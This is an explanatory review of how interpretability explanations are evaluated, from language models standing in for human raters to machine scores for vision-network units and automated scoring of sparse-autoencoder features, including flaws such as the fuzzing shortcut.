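| Improving a diabetes model | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50, 1.00 | 5 of 14 |
| Choosing a film | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41, 0.90 | 13 of 14 |
| Acting on a loan refusal | 200 | 0.51 | 0.15, 0.76 | 14 of 14 |

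Three of the tasks compare only three conditions, so there are six possible orders. One matches people's order exactly and scores 1, two swap one pair of neighbours and score 0.5, and the other three score −0.5 or −1. A random order therefore scores above zero half the time. On the learning task, 13 of the 14 language models scored above zero, and eight matched people's order exactly. This is better than guessing, but language models trained in similar ways may share their mistakes, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

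For loan refusals, the correlation measures only whether the language models, like people, were less willing to carry out plans that required more change. Kenny and colleagues did not have people's ratings of the same 200 plans. They calculated the total change by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies, counting one point for every change of category, and adding up the results. For example, if loan lengths typically vary by 12 months, shortening a loan by 12 months and moving up one savings category would total two points. A language model that based its ratings only on this total would get a correlation of 1. People's willingness was only moderately related to the total, so a higher correlation doesn't mean that a language model is more like a person.

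Results were worst on the diabetes task. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched people's order exactly on the learning and income tasks, but both scored −0.5 on this one. The scoring may be part of the reason, because each attempt was tested on 116 patients and getting one more patient right improved accuracy by almost a percentage point. In a sample of 420 attempts, 40 set a new best, 19 of them by exactly one patient. An AI reviewer found that 21 percent of the responses in that sample contradicted the figures provided, and 16 percent misused the results of earlier attempts. But attempts with these errors were not clearly less successful, so misreading doesn't explain much of the poor result.

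The income study originally had a second part, in which people guessed professions from biographies. The language models did this so well without help that explanations could improve their results only a little, and GPT-4o may have had a similar problem with irises. Kenny and colleagues moved this part to an appendix. For the loan plans, they decided after the fact to leave the number of changes out of the main results and use only their size. They give reasons for both decisions and publish the results they left out, but the averages in the table may look better than those of an analysis planned in advance.

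Language models could also agree with human ratings because they memorized the studies, which were public. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, its answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.21. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was repeating published results. It doesn't rule out memorization in the other 13 language models, or memorization that a direct question fails to reveal.

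### How the order can be right when the scores are wrong

Kenny and colleagues compare a language model to a badly adjusted thermometer. If two thermometers both read five degrees too high, they still show correctly which of two rooms is warmer. In the same way, a language model's average result for explanation *i*, written μ_M(*i*), may differ from people's average, μ_H(*i*), by an error ε(*i*):

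μ_M(*i*) = μ_H(*i*) + ε(*i*)

The language model is certain to put explanations *i* and *j* in the same order as people if the difference between its errors is smaller than the difference between people's averages:

|ε(*i*) − ε(*j*)| < |μ_H(*i*) − μ_H(*j*)|

When a language model stands in for people to rank explanations, the size of its errors matters less than whether they are similar across explanations. In the blood alcohol study, people scored 63.6 percent with one kind of explanation and 61.4 percent with another. A language model that scored 20 points higher with both would get 83.6 and 81.4, and the order would stay the same. If it scored 20 points higher with the first but 23 points higher with the second, it would get 83.6 and 84.4, and the order would be reversed.

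Small gaps should therefore be harder to reproduce than large ones. Kenny and colleagues checked this on 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies. The larger the gap between people's averages, the more language models got the order right, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Language models are thus least dependable when two methods are close, where a researcher would otherwise need a large and expensive human study. A modest human study could also find the differences on which they are most dependable.

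People's order may also be uncertain when the gap between two averages is small. The comparison treats the published averages as fixed, but some of the differences may not have been statistically significant, so a language model that reverses such a pair could be right.

### What a ranking leaves out

An average over many people can hide large differences between them. Kenny and colleagues separate the variation in people's answers into two parts:

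total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people

The first part arises because the same person might answer differently on another day, and the second because people differ in expertise, attention and other ways. Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but this variation may not resemble either part, and the repeated answers don't come from a population that includes both Ana and the bank's engineer.

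More runs don't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that with 100 responses, the language models reproduced on average 93 percent of the comparisons in their own full results, and with 300 responses, 97 percent. A few hundred responses therefore leave little uncertainty about a language model's judgments, but collecting more can't show whether people would judge the same way.

A ranking is sometimes enough. A team with 20 ways of drawing a heat map could use language models to pick three and then test those on people, much as Kenny and colleagues suggest. The team might discard a good method by mistake, but testing on people would reveal if the remaining three were useless.

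A requirement usually sets a threshold, however, so ranking explanations correctly isn't enough to check whether they meet it. Suppose the bank requires that 80 percent of refused applicants can tell from their letter what would have to change for them to get the loan. It tests two letters on a language model, which answers correctly 95 percent of the time with the first and 90 percent with the second. With real applicants, the figures would be 70 and 60 percent. The test correctly identifies the better letter, but both letters pass it even though they violate the requirement.

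## Units inside vision networks: human image tests and a machine score

A heat map explains a single output of a vision network. Researchers can also test how well people understand the network's individual units, and they have built an automatic version of that test.

In a convolutional network, a common type of vision network, a unit is usually a filter that the network applies at every position in the image or in the previous layer's output. This produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The average of the grid is the unit's activation on that image. For example, a grid with the values 0, 0, 8 and 0 gives an activation of 2. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network and rank them by the unit's activation.

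### The two-choice test

Borowski and colleagues turned this ranking into a test. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, one from each end of the ranking, and picks the one that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 percent. The network's activations determine which answer is right, so this test has an oracle.

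Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to check whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more units and may not need to combine several patterns in one. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and others from 400 million images. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

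Participants were right about 80 percent of the time, with little difference between networks. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, although the newer networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. Participants did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

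The 80 percent accuracy also depended on using the most extreme images. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People did not reliably understand the same units well in both tests. Someone who passes the easier test may therefore understand only a unit's strongest responses.

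### Image similarity in place of a participant

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that measures how similar two images look. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity.

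Call the new image that activates the unit strongly A and the other one B. DreamSim compares each of them with the nine strong examples and the nine weak ones. For a unit that responds to lizards, the average similarities might be:

| New image | Similarity to strong examples | Similarity to weak examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (a lizard) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B (a bus) | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

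The gap between the two differences, *d*, is 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. A formula converts it into the probability of a correct choice:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/0.16))

Here *p* is about 0.83. If A and B fit the examples equally well, *d* is 0 and *p* is 0.5, the same as guessing. The machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs of new images. (The published formula multiplies *d* by 0.16 instead of dividing. But with DreamSim's similarities, *p* could then never exceed about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99, so division is probably what the researchers did.)

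The score needs no participants once it is set up, but its design relies on human data. People's judgements shaped DreamSim, and the researchers chose the constant 0.16 to fit human test results for 5 percent of the units in the 2023 data.

### Checking the score against people

On the 2023 data, the correlation between the machine score and people's results was 0.80 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that noise in people's results limits the correlation to about 0.82, because there are only 30 answers per unit. If people would be right about a unit 80 percent of the time in the long run, the figure from 30 answers would typically be off by about seven percentage points.

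For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. These settings probably include the harder tests, where everyone's accuracy falls, and a score that reproduces this fall will correlate well with people's accuracy even if it can't separate similar networks. Two older measures of image similarity matched DreamSim on whole networks, but their correlations for single units were only about 0.5 and 0.7. Topic coherence scores also agreed with people much better on whole models than on single topics.

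The researchers then used the score to make predictions about units that nobody had tested on people. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, another of the nine networks, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. In the two-choice test, 236 people did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with the randomly chosen units from 2023 in between. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, and the two had a correlation of 0.85 over the new units.

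This is better evidence than a match with existing data, because the researchers calculated the scores before anyone took the test. However, using only extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get. The experiment also tested new units in familiar networks, so it is weak evidence of how the score would perform on a new kind of network.

### A survey of 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues next calculated the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They estimated that human tests on the same scale would cost over a billion dollars.

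The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human data from 2023 showed no such trend for natural photographs, but nine networks are too few to detect a moderate one. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a separate cluster of units with scores just above 0.5, which means their strong examples had little visibly in common.

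The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. They suspect the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the units scored above chance, apparently because many responded to colour. A high score therefore shows that a unit's pattern is easy to recognise, but not that the network has learned anything useful.

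The score may also underrate units with more than one meaning. Suppose a unit responds to both lizards and buses, and its strong examples include both. A person would immediately match a new photograph of a bus to the buses. But the photograph doesn't look like the lizards, which lowers its average similarity to the examples. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another of whether they contain several distinct themes.

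### Network Dissection

The machine score measures how recognisable a unit's pattern is but doesn't name the pattern. An older method, *Network Dissection* (2017), names it by comparing each unit with a fixed list of concepts. The method uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept, including colours, textures, objects and scenes.

For each unit, the method finds the parts of the images where activation is in the unit's top 0.5 percent. It then measures how much these areas overlap with the areas marked for a concept, by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either. If a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels, lizards cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a unit counts as a detector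 for a concept if the overlap is above 0.04.

A unit scores badly if it responds to a pattern that people would recognise but Broden doesn't include. The machine score avoids this problem because it needs no list of concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 threshold, even in the network with the best results, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It also notes that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to detect the concept. A high machine score doesn't show this either. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the unit and see what changes.

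### Passing the test by elimination

People can also pass the two-choice test without understanding what a unit responds to. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other must be the right answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them.

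This could change which network seems easier to understand. In the original test, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer leads, with a margin of about 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50. The control experiment shows that 50 percent is the wrong baseline, but the differences between the networks are small, and subtracting a baseline assumes that elimination helps people as much when the strong examples are informative as when they are not.

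The machine score has the same weakness built in. In the example with the lizard and the bus, *d* can be split into two parts:

- A is more similar than B to the strong examples, by 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.
- B is more similar than A to the weak examples, by 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

The second part is elimination. If the strong examples were uninformative, the first part would be zero, but *p* would still be 0.65. The close match between the machine score and people's results could therefore come partly from elimination, a shortcut that can contribute to both.

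### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They studied features found by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where it is active in those photographs.

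In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest activation scores 1. For example, if the average activation is higher than the activation at 70 percent of the pixels, and a participant clicks on a pixel with higher activation than 91 percent of the pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.85.

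In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from one to five. The researchers used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to measure how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. They called this plausibility. They also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. This part of the human study is therefore partly automatic, and CLIP was also one of the networks being tested. The supervised networks still had the highest plausibility scores when the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models.

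The analysis covers six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on large, general datasets and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
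|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 0.80 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of similar size, on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2, but it came last on pointing and on agreement, so asking them how well they understood its features would have been misleading. All the photographs came from ImageNet, which may favour networks trained on similar labelled images.

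Neither task's results correlated significantly with accuracy, so Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not depend on how capable a network is. But with six networks, a correlation has to be around 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Accuracy and pointing correlated at −0.48, close to the trend in the survey of 835 networks, so their data are compatible with the survey's finding that more accurate networks are harder to understand.

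The networks whose features were active in small, confined areas did much better on both tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among single units in 2023 and found no reliable one. The results could differ because of the features, the tasks or the small number of networks.

### Applying the score to foundation models

Some evidence suggests that the machine score would work on foundation models. The nine networks in the 2023 data included two CLIP models, one of them a transformer. In the later survey, that transformer scored lower than a supervised transformer of the same size, and Colin and colleagues found the same order for a similar pair.

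However, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP were not among the nine. The survey doesn't fill this gap, because it included no new human tests and all 835 networks had been trained at least partly on ImageNet. The human check also used ordinary units, while Colin and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders. Elimination could also distort a comparison between old and new networks if it helps more with some networks than with others.

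DreamSim itself may be a problem because its developers tuned it on people's judgements of fine visual similarity. Among the six transformers, those that agreed best with people on fine comparisons were no easier to understand, while those that agreed with people about broad categories were easier. If people make sense of features mainly through broad categories, a measure tuned to fine detail could misjudge features that group things in ways people find strange.

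Colin and colleagues did not calculate the machine score for their six networks, so their results can't show whether it still works. They have people's clicks for about 6,000 features, and scoring a whole network usually takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Calculating the score for those features would show whether it ranks them in the same order as the clicks do. If it didn't, researchers would need to run the two-choice test on the same features, because the mismatch could come from the change of task.

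## Features inside language models: explanations written and scored by other models

Researchers who study language models usually want a written explanation of each unit, so that an engineer can search a model's units for something like "phrases about going back". Other language models write these explanations and usually score them too.

### From neurons to features

Neurons in language models, like those in vision networks, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually explain the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Inside a language model, a long list of numbers represents each token. The autoencoder's first half converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature. The second half tries to rebuild the original list by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature:

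x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the original list, f₁ is how active the first feature is, and d₁ is that feature's pattern. Training adjusts both halves to bring the sum as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with autoencoders of up to 262,000 features, fewer than 60 of which were active at any one token. To explain a feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short texts, marked the words where the feature was active, and asked what the texts had in common. One feature was active in phrases such as "quickly circle back", "forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". For this feature, the answer was words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

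Writing explanations this way costs about $200 per million features. With explanations this cheap, the hard part is finding out which ones are right.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual procedure, which first explains a unit and then scores the explanation. They used it on neurons, and other researchers later applied it to features. It has four steps:

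1. Run many texts through the language model under study and record how active the neuron is at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the texts with the strongest activations and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to GPT-4 again, now in the role of a simulator. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

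The score in the last step is a Pearson correlation over all the tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here *a* is the true activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the explanation is "words about going back", and a simulator makes these predictions:

| | They | were | forced | to | retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
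| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The averages are 2 and 2.4. The numerator is 56 and the denominator is √(80 × 51.2) = 64, so the score is 0.875. The simulator's prediction of activity on "forced" lowers the score.

According to OpenAI's summary of its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

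An explanation might also help a simulator for reasons that no person could follow. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people did prefer the higher-scoring explanations, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

The choice of evaluation texts strongly affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random text usually contains no activity to predict. Researchers therefore often use texts in which the unit is active, sometimes with random texts mixed in. EleutherAI points out that selecting texts this way favours broad explanations. A simulator could predict activity at the word "stop" in every text and still get a high correlation. The mistake would show only in texts where "stop" appears but the unit is inactive, and the evaluation may contain few of those.

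### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced the token-by-token prediction with simpler yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge model uses the explanation to pick out the texts on which a feature should be active. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the judge model answers whether they fit the explanation. The right answer is yes when the marked words activate the feature.

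The recorded activations serve as the oracle for both tasks. A common score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts with the answer yes + share of other texts with the answer no)

Suppose a test contains 20 activating texts and five others. A judge model that always answers yes is right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that accepts 16 of the 20 and rejects four of the five has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

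The two tasks reveal different faults in explanations. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in contracts, and the explanation is just "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the judge model can accept the texts where "the" is marked and reject those where other words are, so the explanation scores well. In detection, the judge model wrongly accepts recipes and football reports, because nearly every text contains "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tasks for this reason.

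Their other reason for leaving simulation behind was its price. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 texts per feature, they estimated these costs for 100,000 features:

| Task | Estimated cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | |

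For the last column, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 texts, on a scale from one (not related) to four (describes the active words). Simulation has only one figure for agreement with these ratings. Fuzzing is cheaper than simulation and agreed with people at least as well, although 81 explanations are too few to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 0.69 and 0.60.

The scores also depend on which examples the explainer was given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the examples with the strongest activations, it wrote narrower explanations that failed more often on weaker activations. When they sampled from the whole range, the explanations covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be informative. Testing only on strong activations would have hidden the failures on weaker ones, as it did for the green-lizard unit.

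### An intruder test without explanations

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer described a clear one badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. They adapted the intruder test for topic models, using short texts instead of single words:

1. Rank the texts that activate a feature by strength and divide them into tenths. Pick one of the tenths at random.
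2. Take four texts from it, each 32 tokens long, and highlight the active words.
3. Add a fifth text that activates other features but not this one. Highlight some of its words at random, about as many as in the other four.
4. Ask a person or a language model which text is the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model. People found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent with the strongest activations, where guessing would give 20 percent. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's.

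However, the people who took the test were the researchers themselves. They knew how it worked and had long experience with such features, so the 65 percent may be higher than other readers would achieve. The figure also does not measure how much readers differ. On a set of 40 features with only three to five questions each, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69, so Claude may resemble one rater more than the other.

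On the same 56 features, Claude's intruder scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with people's, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This favours the intruder test, but that test had an advantage because Claude did exactly the same task as people. The correlation also depends on the language model. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 percent of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's.

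People mostly found the features easier to understand than Claude did. If a requirement set a minimum score, a test with Claude would therefore tend to reject features that people understand. That is usually a safer error than accepting features that they don't.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a score that needs less compute, modelled on the two-choice image test. A small model turned each text into numbers, and the score measured whether activating texts were more similar to one another than to other texts. Its correlation with human judgements was only 0.48. DreamSim did much better on images, but this task is different because one word may determine whether a feature is active. The small model compared whole texts, and the highlighting probably had little effect on the result.

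The highlighting could also make the intruder test too easy. Four texts might have verbs highlighted while the fifth has "of" and half a surname. Even if every text has the same number of highlighted words, a reader could pick the fifth because its highlighting looks arbitrary, without working out what the verbs have in common.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A feature that is active on a single word does well on all these tests, because its explanation is easy to write and an intruder without the word is easy to spot. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such features can come from an untrained language model.

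They used the check that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to heat maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another version, they used the weights from before training. They then trained a new sparse autoencoder on each model and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

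Heap and colleagues measured fuzzing by the probability that the judge model favours a correctly marked text over an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. Only one version scored close to chance. In that version, the trained model received each token as new random numbers every time the token appeared.

That last version suggests that the scores came from regularity in the network's input. In an ordinary random network, the word "lizard" starts as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers keep some of that regularity. An autoencoder can pick it up as a feature, the explainer writes "the word 'lizard'", and the judge model predicts the feature's activity correctly. The score is valid because the explanation does describe the feature, but it doesn't measure what a language model learns from training.

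Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature that is active only on "lizard" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words for going back has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features respond to more abstract patterns. In the random models it stayed low. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature has an abstract meaning, though, because entropy was also high in the version with fresh random numbers, whose features had no meaning.

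The result concerns average scores across features in one family of language models, with one model both writing and scoring the explanations. It also depends on model size. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues' experiment shows that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

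### When a high-scoring explanation is false

A high score for a single explanation can also mislead. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of Bills and colleagues' neuron explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested each in two directions.

First, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The neuron was active on 64 percent of them, which is the explanation's precision. Then they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and found that about 50 percent fitted the explanation, which is its recall. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

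These explanations were among the top 0.6 percent by score, and Huang and colleagues give an example of how a bad one can get there. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five at random. The error can show up only if "2001" appears in one of them. If it appears in 0.1 percent of all texts, the chance of finding it among the five random ones is

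1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

The false half of the explanation would therefore go undetected about 99.5 percent of the time. Testing the explanation on sentences written to contain "2001" would reveal the error immediately.

Even a correct account of when a neuron is active can leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. The explanation and its score would be the same in either case.

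Huang and colleagues tested for causes by moving a neuron's activation from one input to another. If a neuron represents the year, this should work as follows:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

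Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron had such an effect. That alone is weak evidence against the explanations, because a model may spread the same information over many neurons. They therefore also changed groups of neurons, in tasks such as naming a country's capital or choosing the tense of a verb. They selected some groups by how well GPT-4's explanation for the concept had scored, some by how closely the neurons' activity followed the concept in the test sentences, and some at random.

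The groups of neurons selected by explanation did no better than random groups on any task except numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups selected by activity had much larger effects, so the model contained suitable neurons that selection by explanation missed. Selection by activity had the advantage of using the test sentences, but that doesn't explain why selection by explanation did no better than chance on the other tasks.

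Bills and colleagues had defined a causal score too. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 on average and the constant average changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because this score takes a lot of computation, and they found the correlation a reasonable proxy. Huang and colleagues' results suggest more caution, although their test is stricter. A neuron with little influence can get a good ablation score from slightly better predictions, even though changing its activation won't change the answer.

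Both studies concerned neurons in GPT-2, and results for features may be better. Paulo and colleagues tested features by strengthening one while the language model wrote, then checking whether the resulting text made the explanation more likely. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, but no simple explanation covered the texts that activated it. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. A feature that fails fuzzing may therefore still be interpretable by its effects, in which case a tester who used only fuzzing would wrongly report a violation.

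### A rule that ignores the explanation

Fuzzing is supposed to measure how much an explanation helps a judge model. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the test items can reveal the answers without any explanation.

Chen studied scores on Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations of features. The main sample consists of 500 random features from one autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. Almost all the judgements came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run contains 20 activating texts and five others. The shortcut arises from how the software builds them:

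1. It cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active. That point is therefore the ninth token, in the centre, in 91.3 percent of these texts.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in the text. The ninth token nearly always gets a mark.
3. The other texts have no active tokens, so the software picks random tokens to mark. It restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same positions in text after text, and almost never in the centre.
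4. It also puts more marks in these texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating ones.

Anyone who knows how the marks are placed can answer without the explanation, or even the words. The rule "yes if the ninth token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969. The stored AI judgements, which used the explanations, reached 0.838.

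Changing the length of the texts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 27 newer runs on a Gemma model, the texts were longer and the most active token could be anywhere, so the first rule's score fell to 0.552. But the rule that counts the marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the AI judges. In the current version of EleutherAI's software, every non-activating text has a mark in one particular position, where activating texts rarely have one, and a rule based on this scored 0.978.

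Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, and the figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the website had used. If the marks in the non-activating texts were actually in different random positions each time, the first rule would score 0.880, which is not reliably better than the AI judges. The second rule is safer evidence because it uses the number of marks, which doesn't depend on their positions, but its score still depends on Chen having identified the right code.

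The existence of the shortcut also doesn't show that the AI judges used it. A judge using it would reject activating texts without a central mark and accept other texts with one. The first 50 features included only 16 such cases for each of three judges. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts and rejected all five of the others, so they rarely followed the shortcut. They did tend to score higher on features where counting marks worked better. This could be because they noticed the number of marks, or because features with a few sharp activations are easier to judge.

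Simulation has a similar weakness, because it pools tokens from different texts. If a neuron is active only on the last word of "They were forced to retreat" and inactive throughout a second five-word sentence, predicting equal activity on every word of the first sentence and none in the second gives a correlation of 0.33, without identifying the right word. OpenAI's published data list the five texts with the strongest activations first. In a sample of 400 neurons, Chen found that predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it had no access to the order, and Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. But the comparison shows that predictions can score about 0.2 without identifying which words activate a neuron.

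### Does the shortcut change which features look best?

If the shortcut raised every feature's score equally, researchers could still use the scores to rank features. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and on new texts cut at random points, where the centre has no special role. Its average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts and 0.331 on the new ones. But the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts followed its scores on the new texts more closely than they followed the central-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the experiment did not show that the shortcut changes the ranking.

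It didn't rule this out either. The experiment used one judge and 49 features, and the new texts were also longer. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial scores, it detected a problem only once the cropping had a weight of about 0.6 in the mix, so it would have missed a smaller distortion.

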